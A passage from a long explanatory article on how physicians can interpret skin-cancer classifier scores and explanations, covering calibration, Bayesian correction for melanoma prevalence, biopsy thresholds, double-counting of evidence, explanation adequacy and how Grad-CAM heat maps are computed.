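|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Under 15% | 17 | 2,118 | 0.8% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 15–25% | 17 | 398 | 4% |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 25–35% | 28 | 163 | 15% |
| Above 3.5 | Over 35% | 272 | 288 | 49% |

DEXI overstated the chance of cancer in both middle groups, by a factor of about two in one and more than three in the other. The Mayo figures also suggest overstatement, though less strongly. Weighting each group's average score by its number of lesions gives an overall average of 4.1. That corresponds to a 41% chance of cancer if Mayo's version works as Mevorach and colleagues describe, while 33% of the lesions were cancers.

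A developer can also publish how often lesions with each score turned out to be cancer, rather than present the score itself as a probability. DermaSensor (2025), which makes a hand-held device that shines light into the skin and analyses the light that comes back, did this in a press release. Of 1,579 lesions in its primary care study, 224, or 14%, were skin cancers. Positive results carry a score from 1 to 10, and 6% of the lesions scoring 1 were cancers, compared with 61% of those scoring 10. So a positive result with a score of 1 should make the physician less worried than she was before the test, because it lowers the chance of cancer from 14% to 6%. It counts as positive only because the company set the cutoff low enough to miss very few cancers.

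### Correcting for how common melanoma is

DermaSensor's 61% applies where about 14% of the lesions are cancers. In a clinic where cancer is rarer, the same score means a lower chance. The correction follows from Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is:

odds after the score = likelihood ratio of the score × odds before it

The likelihood ratio works as it did for width, with the score as the finding. If the classifier is calibrated on its training set, its stated probability is already the answer to this calculation for that set:

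score's odds = likelihood ratio × training odds

Here the training odds are the odds of melanoma among the training lesions. (If the developers recalibrated the scores on another set, the odds in that set are the ones that matter.) Dividing by the training odds recovers the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by the odds in the physician's own clinic gives her the number she needs:

posterior odds = score's odds × (clinic odds ÷ training odds)

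The numbers in this example are only illustrative. The 80% score corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If half of the training lesions were melanomas, the training odds are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 4. If 5% of the lesions the physician would photograph are melanomas, her clinic odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of 4/23, about 17%.

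Counting lesions may help. Of 2,000 lesions in her clinic, 100 are melanomas and 1,900 are not. Suppose that 20% of melanomas and 5% of the other lesions get a score of 80%, which keeps the ratio at 4. Then 20 melanomas and 95 other lesions get this score, so 17% of the lesions with this score are melanomas. The classifier is still four times as likely to give the score to a melanoma, but most lesions with the score are not melanomas because other lesions are 19 times as common.

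Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it leaves a score of 50% unchanged, and in this clinic 50% should become 5%. A developer who has fixed the classifier's overconfidence can therefore still give the physician a probability that is far too high for her patients.

The same correction applies to the PROVE-AI study, in which about 22% of the flagged lesions were melanomas. According to the ISIC Archive, which holds the study's images, only patients who had already agreed to a biopsy to rule out melanoma could take part. About 16% of their lesions were melanomas. A flag had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so in the clinic where 5% of lesions are melanomas, a flagged lesion would have a 7% to 8% chance of being melanoma.

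All of this assumes that lesions within each class look similar in the training data and in the clinic. Melanomas may be rarer in the clinic, but the same share of them must get each score, and likewise for benign lesions. The Barcelona data show how badly this assumption can fail. Of the nevi that the dermatologists had decided to remove, 53% scored above 1.5, compared with 24% of those they had only monitored, which had stayed stable over at least three visits or 18 months. Both groups count as nevi, but the removed ones looked more like melanoma to the dermatologists, and the software also tended to score them as more like melanoma.

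The same software can have different likelihood ratios in different settings. Mevorach and colleagues tested DEXI on 302 Italian lesions that surgeons had removed because they looked suspicious. With a cutoff of 3.5, it had a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 70.4%, so a score above the cutoff had a likelihood ratio of about 3. In Barcelona, where most of the benign lesions had never seemed worth removing, the same version with the same cutoff had a likelihood ratio of about 8.

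If the physician's benign lesions look more harmless than those in the training set, 17% may be too low. If her melanomas are earlier and harder to recognise, 17% may be too low or too high. It is still a much better starting point than 80%, but a clinic that intends to use a classifier for years should collect scores and outcomes for its own patients' lesions, including those it only monitors, and use them to draw its own reliability diagram.

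The physician also has to choose the right pretest probability, here 5%. It should be the share of melanomas among the lesions she would run through the classifier, not among all moles or all her patients. A dermatologist who photographs only worrying lesions has a higher pretest probability than one who photographs everything. If she raises it further because this lesion is asymmetric, she risks counting the same evidence twice. An interface could show the assumption beside the result, for example "17%, if 5% of the lesions you photograph are melanomas", and let her change the 5%.

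### When the chance is high enough to biopsy

How high the chance must be depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let p be the chance of melanoma. If the physician doesn't biopsy, the expected harm is p times the harm of a missed melanoma. If she does, it is (1 − p) times the harm of a needless excision. Biopsy is the better choice when

p ÷ (1 − p) > harm of a needless excision ÷ harm of a missed melanoma

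If she judges a missed melanoma to be 19 times as bad as a needless excision, the right-hand side is 1/19, and she should biopsy whenever the chance of melanoma is above 1/20, or 5%. The 19 is a value judgement and can't be determined from an image. At a ratio of 99, the threshold would be 1%.

Both 17% and 80% are well above 5%, so the physician should biopsy the lesion in either case. But the correction changes what she should tell the patient. At 17%, she can honestly say that the lesion is probably harmless, but that about one in six like it is a melanoma, so it should come out. At 80%, she would have to prepare the patient for a cancer diagnosis. A patient who hears "probably melanoma" when the real chance is 17% may be needlessly afraid while waiting for the laboratory result.

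The physician's estimate of the probability of melanoma matters again when the pathology report comes back. Suppose, for illustration, that pathologists call 10% of melanomas benign and correctly call 95% of benign lesions benign. After a benign report, a physician who started at 17% should lower her estimate to about 2%. One who started at 80% should still be at about 30%, which would be a good reason to ask a second pathologist to look at the slide. Starting from the wrong number could therefore lead her to question a correct report.

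The 5% threshold applies when the alternative to biopsy is sending the patient home for good. If the physician monitors the patient instead, a melanoma may be found a few months later rather than missed. If she thinks that such a delay is only four times as bad as a needless excision, the threshold for biopsy over monitoring rises to 20%, so she should biopsy at 80% but monitor at 17%.

Physicians differ in how they weigh missed cancers against false alarms. Dermatology Times (2026) reports that physicians in the Lyon comparison with PanDerm gave up specificity to avoid missing cancers, which amounts to using a low threshold. In Personal Care Insights' *SciBase streamlines biopsy decisions using augmented intelligence*, Pia Renaudin, chief executive of the device maker SciBase, describes parallel studies in which American dermatologists detected more melanomas than German ones but also biopsied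 more lesions overall. She says the main theory is fear of malpractice claims. She has a product to sell, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, some of the difference comes from the consequences a doctor faces for a mistake, which an explanation of the classifier can't change.

### What a DEXI score says about melanoma

The Mayo study proposed 3.0 as the boundary between monitoring and biopsy. HealthDay gives the sensitivity as 93.7%, which matches 74 of the 79 cancers. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la herramienta con IA que podría ser clave para detectar cáncer de piel* (2026) gives 93.4%, which doesn't match any whole number of cancers out of 79, so HealthDay's figure is probably right. The diagnoses HealthDay lists add up to 239 lesions, although the study had 261. The other 22 could have been borderline cases, but HealthDay doesn't account for them.

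With a sensitivity of 93.7% and a specificity of 75%, there are two likelihood ratios:

score above the cutoff: 0.937 ÷ (1 − 0.75) ≈ 3.7

score below the cutoff: (1 − 0.937) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.08

A score above the cutoff multiplies the odds of skin cancer by almost four, and a score below it divides them by about twelve. The physician's final estimate therefore also depends on how likely she thought cancer was before she saw the score.

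| Chance of skin cancer before the score | After a score above 3.0 | After a score below 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, as among Mayo's biopsied lesions | 65% | 4% |
| 5% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

The last row is realistic for software that examines every mark on a patient's skin. Gotkine (2026) describes a dataset of about 401,000 lesion images taken from whole-body photographs, of which 393 showed malignant lesions. The Mayo patients were photographed with the Vectra WB360. *The SLICE-3D dataset* explains that this system's software can find lesions automatically, so it would be easy to score all of them. Among such lesions, only about one in 270 of those above the cutoff would be a cancer. In a news report by AJMC, researchers who tested a melanoma app in primary care warned against using it to check all of a patient's lesions, because this could produce an unmanageable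 number of false positives.

With a biopsy threshold of 5%, DEXI's cutoff of 3.0 changes the decision only when the pretest probability is between about 1.4% and 38%. Below that range, even a score above the cutoff doesn't justify a biopsy. A dermatologist who already puts the probability of cancer above that range should biopsy the lesion whatever its score.

Every lesion in the study had been biopsied, so the study compares using the cutoff with biopsying every lesion. If the dermatologists had followed the cutoff, they would have spared patients 120 needless biopsies and missed five cancers. That is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than 24 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The study can't show how many cancers DEXI would find among lesions that the dermatologists chose not to biopsy. The cutoff also seems to have been chosen and tested on the same lesions, which tends to make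 a cutoff look more accurate than it will be on new lesions.

None of these figures is a probability of melanoma. The score adds up the probabilities of three cancers, so a lesion can score 8 when DEXI assigns a very high probability to basal cell carcinoma and a very low one to melanoma. A physician who took a higher score to mean "more like melanoma" would be misled, because melanomas at Mayo scored lower on average than the other skin cancers (6.0 against 7.8). To judge how likely melanoma is, she needs the probability that DEXI assigns to melanoma alone, or a record of how melanomas and nevi score.

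Serra-García and colleagues provide such a record, and it is less reassuring. They compared 117 melanomas with 2,878 nevi at cutoffs of 2.5 and 3.5, on either side of Mayo's 3.0. Sensitivity for melanoma was 77.8% at the lower cutoff and 64.1% at the higher one, so 26 and 42 melanomas fell below them. A score below the cutoff divides the odds of melanoma by only about four at 2.5 and two and a half at 3.5, rather than by twelve. If a physician starts at 5%, the chance of melanoma falls to between 1.3% and 2%.

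Most of the Barcelona melanomas were very early, and 70% had not grown below the outermost layer of the skin. According to Infobae, DEXI also did worse at Mayo on very early lesions and on severely atypical nevi, and the Mayo researchers call for a larger prospective study at several centres. Dermatologists most want help with these early and atypical lesions, because they don't need a score for the obvious ones.

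A single cutoff also hides differences between scores on the same side of it. In Barcelona, a score between 2.5 and 3.5 had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 for skin cancer, while a score above 3.5 had one of about 8. Applying Mayo's average ratio of 3.7 would probably make the physician too worried about a score of 3.1 and not worried enough about a score of 9.

### Intervals, sets of diagnoses and abstention

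A single percentage doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, so the explanation can add an interval. Of the 191 Barcelona lesions that scored between 2.5 and 3.5, 28 were cancers, or 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%. If the physician's threshold is 5%, the whole interval is above it, so more data on these scores would be unlikely to change her decision. If her threshold is 20%, the decision is close.

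The interval describes how precisely researchers have measured the frequency of cancer in this group of lesions. Even if the interval is narrow and centered on 50%, her patient's lesion is as likely to be benign as malignant. The interval also doesn't account for differences between Barcelona and her own clinic, which may matter more than chance variation. Some developers instead train several networks and report the range of their answers as the interval. That range measures how much the networks disagree, but they may all have learned the same mistake from the same images. Developers should therefore state in the interface what the interval measures.

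A second format is a set of possible diagnoses, such as "melanoma or nevus". The standard method for building this set is **conformal prediction**. The developers run the classifier on lesions with known diagnoses and record the probability it gave each correct diagnosis. They then find a cutoff that 95% of these probabilities reach. For a new lesion, the classifier lists every diagnosis whose probability reaches the cutoff. If new lesions come from the same population as the old ones, the list will contain the correct diagnosis about 95% of the time.

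The 95% guarantee is an average over all lesions, so a physician who sees a list without melanoma can't conclude that the chance of melanoma is at most 5%. If 5% of lesions are melanomas, a classifier could leave melanoma off the list for every one of them, and its lists could still contain the correct diagnosis 95% of the time. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate cutoff for melanoma, so that the list includes it for 95% of melanomas. How strongly its absence counts against melanoma then depends on how often the list also omits it for harmless lesions.

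A list of possible diagnoses is most useful when the classifier often confuses particular ones. DEXI put 46 of the 54 melanomas in Mevorach and colleagues' study in the right category, but only 9 of the 26 benign keratoses. For a keratosis, listing two or three candidates would reflect the classifier's uncertainty better than giving one wrong name, and the physician could look for signs that distinguish them. Without probabilities, though, she can't see which candidate is more likely or compare the chance of cancer with her biopsy threshold.

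The classifier can also abstain. DERM+, a device that examines smartphone photographs taken through a dermoscopic lens, first checks whether each image is suitable. In a study that HealthDay describes, 992 of 1,074 images passed. The accuracy figures for such a device apply only to the images it accepts. If it rejects a photograph because the nurse's hand shook, the physician has learned nothing about the lesion. Her estimate of the chance of cancer should stay at the pretest probability, and she should take another picture.

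An abstention can be more informative when the lesion itself causes it. Suppose a classifier abstains on lesions unlike those it was trained on, and does so for 20% of melanomas but only 5% of benign lesions. An abstention then has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the 80% score in the worked example, and should raise a credence of 5% to about 17%. A physician who took it for a technical fault and sent the patient home would be ignoring evidence strong enough to justify a biopsy. The screen should therefore show the reason for the abstention, and the developers should report, for each reason, how many of the lesions turned out to be melanomas.

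## What a stated reason such as asymmetry should tell the physician

Besides a probability, the physician's screen shows reasons. "Melanoma, because it is asymmetric and large" combines three claims:

- The lesion is asymmetric and large.
- Asymmetry and large size are evidence of melanoma.
- The model's output depended on the asymmetry and the size.

A physician who sees that the lesion is asymmetric has confirmed only that the feature is present, though she may feel that she has confirmed the whole explanation. Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false, and each needs a different kind of check.

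### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a lesion is asymmetric but only 4 mm wide, and a network flags it because of a surgeon's ink mark on the skin beside it. The explanation mentions asymmetry, which the lesion does have, but asymmetry wasn't why the network flagged it. Asymmetry is also almost no evidence in a lesion like this one, since its likelihood ratio was only about 1 in *Melanocytic lesions ≤ 6mm*, the Brazilian series.

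If the network flags a symmetric lesion because of the ink but the explanation lists asymmetry, the only true part of the explanation is the general claim that asymmetric lesions are more often melanomas. A hair across the edge of a small, round mole can cause a different error, because the network may compute a high asymmetry from the hair and raise its score. The explanation then correctly reports what the output depended on, but the mole is symmetric, and even real asymmetry would have meant little in a mole that small.

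The physician can check whether the lesion has the stated feature by looking at it. *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* explains that, for the two-axis comparison in the dermoscopic rule, she places the axes where they make the lesion look as symmetric as possible. She then gives it one point for each axis across which the halves differ. Most computer methods for measuring asymmetry have concentrated on the outline. If a lesion has a round outline but all its dark pigment on one side, a dermatologist would call it asymmetric, while such a program may classify it as symmetric, so the physician needs to know which kind of asymmetry the explanation refers to. She needs a ruler to check size. The Brazilian researchers attached a millimetre scale to the relaxed skin and measured every lesion before removing it. If the network's photograph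 had no scale, "large" may mean only that the camera was close to the skin.

To judge whether a feature is evidence of melanoma, the physician needs a likelihood ratio computed from records of many similar lesions, which she can't get by examining the patient. In the Brazilian series, streaks (dark lines near the lesion's edge) appeared in 20.3% of the melanomas and 9.5% of the other lesions, a ratio of about 2. Areas without visible structure appeared in 86.2% of the melanomas and 74.0% of the other lesions. That difference was statistically significant, but the ratio is only about 1.2, so learning that a small lesion has such an area should hardly change her mind. The colour white had a ratio of nearly 9, but only four of the 481 lesions showed it.

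To check whether the model relied on asymmetry, someone has to test the model itself, for example by changing that feature and seeing whether the output changes. The physician can't check this by examining the lesion or reading the medical literature. Post-hoc explanations come from a separate procedure run after the prediction, and *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* warns that people can misuse them to attribute a decision to an irrelevant but acceptable feature. Asymmetry would be well suited to such misuse because dermatologists accept it as a sign of melanoma and can often see it themselves.

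A reason in clinical terms at least shows the physician what to check. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) points out that if a program highlights the part of a scan where a physician sees a kidney, she doesn't know whether the program responded to the kidney or to something else there. By contrast, a reason such as a high glucose value has a clear meaning, and she can compare it with what else she knows about the patient.

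### Counting the same evidence twice

The physician can draw the wrong conclusion even when all three claims are true. In a hypothetical example, asymmetry and large size each have a likelihood ratio of 2. Large melanomas are asymmetric as often as small ones, and the same is true of moles, so the two features are independent given the diagnosis and their ratios multiply to 4. The model uses only these two features, and its developers have corrected its score for how common melanoma is in this clinic.

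Before considering the lesion's size or asymmetry, the physician puts the chance of melanoma at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She sees that the lesion is large and asymmetric, multiplies the odds by 4, and gets 4 to 19, or 17%. Then she turns on the classifier, which also gives 17%. She knows that such a score multiplies the odds by 4, so she multiplies again and gets 16 to 19, or 46%. She should have stayed at 17%, because the score is based only on the two features she had already counted.

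A physician who has noticed only the size would put the probability of cancer at about 10%. If the explanation then points out an asymmetry she missed, and she looks again and finds it, she is right to raise her estimate to 17%.

Suppose instead that she looks again and finds the lesion symmetric, so the model was wrong about the asymmetry. The lesion's size is then the model's only remaining reason, and the probability of melanoma it supports falls to about 10%. Symmetry is also evidence against melanoma. Caraviello and colleagues report that 43% of melanomas and 72% of other lesions are symmetric, a ratio of 0.6, which lowers her estimate to about 6%.

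| What she counted before seeing the score | Her credence at that point | If she treats the score as fresh evidence | Correct credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 5% | 17% | 17% |
| Size only | 10% | 30% | 17% |
| Size and asymmetry | 17% | 46% | 17% |
| Size and symmetry, where the model was wrong | 6% | 20% | 6% |

The classifier reports 17% in all four cases. Without its reasons, she can't tell which row she is in, because she doesn't know what evidence the 17% already reflects. If she would biopsy above 20% and monitor below it, double counting leads her to biopsy a lesion she should have monitored.

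*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) uses a scale that makes the mistake easy to see. The **weight of evidence** of a finding is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and it adds to the logarithm of the odds:

log odds after the finding = log odds before it + weight of evidence

With logarithms to base 2, ratios of 1, 2 and 4 have weights of 0, 1 and 2. Findings that count against the diagnosis have negative weights. In the example, asymmetry and size each have a weight of 1, and the score has a weight of 2. The score's weight is the sum of the other two, so it adds no further weight for a physician who has already counted both.

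Real models rarely use only the features on a short list. If a score had a ratio of 6 and asymmetry and size accounted for 4 of it, the remaining factor of 1.5 would be evidence the physician had not yet counted, and it would raise her estimate from 17% to 24%. A list without weights doesn't show this remainder. An interface could show it as a separate line, such as "everything else: 1.5", but she couldn't check what it consisted of.

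Features are also rarely independent. The Brazilian figures suggest that asymmetry is weaker evidence in small lesions, though selection may explain some of that. A model that adds up weights as if its features were independent can therefore itself double-count evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a skin cancer tool that works this way. Its named features include both a typical and an atypical pigment network, and a lesion with one presumably tends to lack the other. Giving such a pair a single joint weight would avoid the problem.

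Radiologists seem to make the physician's mistake in practice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without a neural network's predictions. Judged against the average opinion of five chest specialists, the network was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists moved their estimates toward the network's, which helped when its prediction was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The team also compared some of the radiologists' estimates for the same patient with and without the prediction. In the model that best fitted these data, radiologists gave the prediction too little weight relative to their own reading and treated the two as independent, even though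 both came from the same X-ray.

These errors don't reliably cancel. Suppose the physician with the pigmented lesion ignores the overlap but gives the score only half its weight, so that it doubles her odds. Her estimate rises from 17% to 30% if she has already counted both features, which is still too high, and from 5% to 10% if she has counted neither, which is too low.

The instructions had told the radiologists that the network used only the X-ray, so a general description of the model's inputs was not enough to prevent the mistake. They saw the network's probabilities but no reasons for them. A list of findings would have shown them where the network's evidence overlapped with theirs, but the experiment didn't test whether they would have adjusted for the overlap correctly.

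### What makes an explanation adequate

Philosophers of science have traditionally required both an explanation and what it explains to be true. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that nobody can meet this requirement for a particular output of a deep neural network, whose internal state may consist of millions of interdependent values. He proposes understanding as the goal instead, because people can understand something through a representation that is partly false. A subway map distorts the distances between stations so that passengers can read it, but it must have the right lines, stations and connections. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for such representations, and how true is enough depends on their purpose.

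For the physician's purpose, a list of reasons is true enough if what it omits would not change what she ought to believe enough to matter to her decision. If the model in the example also responded slightly to colour, with a ratio of 1.1, the correct figure would be 19% instead of 17%, and leaving colour out would do little harm. If an ink mark had contributed a factor of 4, half of the score's weight of evidence would come from something not on the list. The explanation would then be seriously false, even if both listed features were real and the model had used them.

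Páez takes the ability to answer what-if questions as a sign of understanding. In his example, someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth knows why it is warming. But he doesn't understand why, because he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted. Similarly, a physician who reads "asymmetry and size" can't say how far the score would fall if the lesion were symmetric. With a ratio beside each feature, she can work out that it would fall from 17% to 10%, or to 6% if the model counts symmetry as evidence against melanoma.

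Páez would not accept that the physician understood the model if she had learned what the score depended on only by altering the picture and watching the score. He thinks such tinkering supports only weak generalisations, and that true what-if reasoning requires some knowledge of how the whole model works. She therefore has good reason not to assume that the next lesion's score will respond in the same way. But to decide about this patient, she needs to know only what the score depended on here.

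The explanation must also be contrastive, which Páez defines as answering "why p rather than q?" and not just "why p?" The physician wants to know why the lesion is a melanoma rather than a nevus, and a feature that separates these two may not separate melanoma from other diagnoses. If melanomas were asymmetric twice as often as nevi but no more often than benign keratoses, asymmetry would help her rule out a nevus but not a keratosis. A single ratio for melanoma against all other diagnoses averages over these comparisons.

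The average depends on which other diagnoses went into it. Le and colleagues trained their models on 1,000 images of each of seven diagnoses, so "not melanoma" was an equal mixture of six conditions, including rare ones. A dermatologist who examines pigmented lesions mostly compares melanomas with nevi. A weight of evidence computed from the equal mixture may therefore be too high or too low for her patients, even if every image was labeled correctly.

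An explanation must also suit the person who receives it. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, define **causability** as the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding, with "effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction", in a particular context of use. They model this measure on usability, which measures how well people can use a product. They treat explainability as a property of a system and causability as a property of a person. By explanation, they mean the kind that physicians give one another in medical reports. Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, adds that the expert should be able to ask why a result occurred and what would have happened under other conditions.

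Causability is a better measure of an explanation than whether physicians like it, but it strangely includes satisfaction. A physician might be completely satisfied with "asymmetry and size" when the network had responded to ink. Her satisfaction would raise the explanation's causability without giving her any more justification for her belief. Causability is also hard to measure for most classifiers because, as Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge, it requires a causal model, which most machine learning lacks, or a mapping from the algorithm's output to such a model.

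Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, combine several of these ideas in three principles. Medical explanations should support intervention, suit their audience, and be explicitly tested for whether they increase or distort justified trust. A physician needs enough causal and probabilistic detail to justify what she does, a patient needs an account in everyday language, and a regulator needs something to audit. Mattioli and Pelillo criticise heat maps in a breast cancer classifier because they show at best that a region correlates with the output, not why it supports the diagnosis.

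### Evidence of melanoma or its cause

Asymmetry looks like a poor reason under the principle that explanations should support intervention. *Towards the automatic detection of skin lesion shape asymmetry* explains that melanomas tend to grow uncontrollably and at an irregular rate, whereas benign pigmented lesions are usually circular and symmetric. The disease causes the asymmetry, so making the lesion symmetric would not treat the disease.

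"Because" can introduce a cause, as in "the lesion is asymmetric because it is a melanoma", or a reason for believing something, as in "it is a melanoma because it is asymmetric" or "there must be a fire, because I can see smoke". A physician deciding whether to biopsy needs a reason for belief. A cause can also be such a reason. Years of sunburn raise the probability of melanoma, and she can use this information even though no one can undo the sunburn.

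Mattioli and Pelillo say that feature attribution, which reports how much each feature influenced an output, may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. A biopsy is an intervention, but the classifier only has to supply the chance of melanoma. The rest of the justification comes from the harm of each possible mistake and the medical knowledge that early removal usually cures. Their case for a causal explanation is stronger when a model recommends a drug. Patients with a certain feature may have done well on the drug for a reason unrelated to it, and then giving it to the next such patient would not help.

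Knowing why melanomas are asymmetric still helps the physician judge how much weight to give a particular asymmetry. If a mole is asymmetric because another doctor once removed half of it, she should discount the asymmetry, whatever its ratio in a published series. Relying on the mechanism alone can also mislead her. Because melanomas grow irregularly, she might expect small ones to be asymmetric too, but 54% of the small Brazilian melanomas were symmetric, perhaps because they had not been growing for long.

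The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, whose view Mattioli and Pelillo describe, hold that a causal claim in medicine needs both evidence of a mechanism and evidence that cause and effect occur together more often than chance would predict. A diagnostic reason such as asymmetry seems to need similar evidence, although it isn't a claim about what caused the disease. How often the feature occurs in patients with and without the disease determines how much weight it should get, and the mechanism helps the physician recognise patients to whom that weight doesn't apply.

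The explanation needs to identify a cause of the model's score. "The output depended on the asymmetry" means that the asymmetry helped produce the score, and that without it the score would normally have been different. The fact that asymmetric lesions tend to get high scores would not establish this, because the network might be responding to another feature that these lesions usually have.

### Working criteria for a stated reason

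These requirements give five criteria for a stated reason such as asymmetry. The lesion should have the stated feature, and the model should have used that feature in its classification. The reason should also include how diagnostic the feature is, tell the physician something new, and be open to challenge.

A stated reason should be true of the lesion, as explanations are traditionally required to be. Relaxing that requirement for simplicity gains nothing when the physician can look at the lesion herself. Dermatologists can disagree about asymmetry because it is a matter of judgement, but they disagree less about it than about many other signs. *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* describes a consensus meeting on dermoscopy where asymmetry was one of three criteria that stood out as especially important for recognising malignant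 lesions, and experts agreed well on all three. The interface can reduce the remaining disagreement by being specific. If it says "The colours differ across both axes", the physician knows where to look and can find out if the statement is wrong.

Mattioli and Pelillo insist that explanations be faithful, meaning that they report what drove the model's output, because explanations that are merely plausible can produce misplaced confidence. If asymmetry is evidence of melanoma, the lesion's asymmetry is a good reason for suspicion whether or not the model used it, but the physician needs to know what the score was based on to decide how much it should change her estimate. Suppose she has already counted asymmetry and size but overlooked an independent blue-grey patch with a ratio of 4, and the model responded to the patch. Her credence should be 46%. If the explanation wrongly lists asymmetry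 and size, which the lesion does have, she will conclude that the score adds nothing and stay at 17%, which is too low.

The requirement that each reason come with a stated weight comes from work on weight of evidence. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a patient who may have flu. Having a fever is strong evidence for flu, not having a cough is substantial evidence against it, and not having nausea is no evidence either way. Absent signs therefore need weights too, and a list of only the signs present leaves them out. Words such as "strong" are easier to read than ratios, but the physician can't combine them with a pretest probability.

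A more serious difficulty is that asymmetry has no single correct weight, since published ratios range from about 1 to about 4. It is probably best to show the physician both the weight the model gave asymmetry and the weight asymmetry has had in lesions like this one. If the model doubled the odds for asymmetry in a 4 mm lesion, but the closest published series supports a ratio of 1, the physician has grounds to halve the model's reported odds.

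The explanation should include reasons the physician already knows, but help her separate them from new ones. Páez's emphasis on what the listener already knows, together with the double-counting example, supports the criterion that a reason be new to her, though taken literally this is too strict. If the model's reasons are the two features she has already counted, she needs to learn this to avoid going to 46%. Agreement can also be informative if she was unsure whether the lesion was asymmetric, provided that the model doesn't tend to misjudge the same lesions as she does. Software can't identify what she has noticed unless she records it, and asking her to do so before she sees the score would take time in every consultation. It would be quicker to show each feature's ratio, so that she can leave out those she has counted.

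The criterion that a reason be open to challenge comes from evaluative AI, an approach Tim Miller proposes in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The software presents evidence for and against each diagnosis the physician is considering, instead of recommending one and defending it. In Miller's skin lesion example, the location on the back, the colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support basal cell carcinoma, while the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour count against it. The physician weighs this evidence alongside what she knows and makes the diagnosis herself.

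Le and colleagues' tool puts this into practice. The user uploads a dermoscopic image and chooses one of seven diagnoses, and the tool shows how strongly each feature supports or counts against that diagnosis. In a test on 140 images, the version with named features scored about one to four points below the ordinary networks on a 100-point measure of accuracy, so using named features need not reduce accuracy much. The features come from a different checklist and do not include asymmetry or diameter. The paper reports no test of whether the tool helps dermatologists.

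*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) gives the physician a way to act on her disagreement. Each feature's weight of evidence gets a multiplier, which the paper writes as γ, before the software adds up the total:

total weight = γ₁ × weight of feature 1 + γ₂ × weight of feature 2 + …

A clinician who rejects a feature in effect sets its γ to 0. In the constructed example, rejecting asymmetry leaves a total weight of 1 and a probability of about 10%. That probability is right if she can't tell whether the lesion is asymmetric. If she can see that it is symmetric, the software should also count the symmetry against melanoma and report about 6%. An interface therefore needs separate controls for "ignore this feature" and "this feature is absent".

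Such controls could make a stubborn physician's judgment worse. If she is convinced that a lesion is harmless, she can strike out every reason for melanoma until the probability matches her opinion. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* mentions a related risk, that ambiguous post-hoc explanations can feed confirmation bias. The three claims suggest a limit on what she should be able to change. She can examine the lesion better than the network can, so the software should let her correct the network on whether it is asymmetric. Her impression of one patient is poor evidence of how often asymmetric lesions are melanomas, and no evidence of what drove the network's output. She should be able to question those two claims, but she would need data on other lesions, or a test of the model, to show that she was right.

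## Choosing between heat maps, similar cases, named features and written rationales

A physician has to know what the classifier's reasons are before she can check them. For the asymmetric lesion, the software might colour part of the photograph, show her similar lesions, list features such as grey patterns, or write a short paragraph. In *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024) found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen used image-based explanations, and eight used text built from concepts dermatologists already know.

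A physician may want to know which part of the lesion influenced the score, which property of that part mattered, how strong the evidence is, and what would have led to a different answer. Each form of explanation suits some of these questions better than others.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the photograph according to how much each region contributed to the score. Allen and colleagues most often encountered Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on networks with convolutional layers, which apply small pattern detectors across the whole image. Each detector produces a **feature map**, a grid of numbers that are high wherever its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last of these layers, where the patterns are complex but the grid still preserves their positions.

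1. Run the photograph through the network and take the raw score for melanoma, y, before the network converts it to a probability.
2. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient, which is how fast y would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all Z cells of a map. The result is the weight of that map, α.
4. At each position, multiply each map's number by its weight, add up the products, and replace any negative total with zero.
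5. Stretch the grid to the size of the photograph and colour it.

If Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, steps 3 and 4 are:

αₖ = (1 ÷ Z) × sum over all cells of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = the larger of 0 and α₁A₁(i, j) + α₂A₂(i, j) + …

Suppose a network has only two feature maps. One responds to dark, ragged edges and has a weight of 0.5 for melanoma. The other responds to an even network of pigment lines and has a weight of −0.3. At the lower left edge of the lesion, the maps have values of 4 and 1, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. In the middle, the values are 0 and 3, so the total is −0.9, which is set to 0. The physician sees a red patch at the lower left and no colour in the middle.

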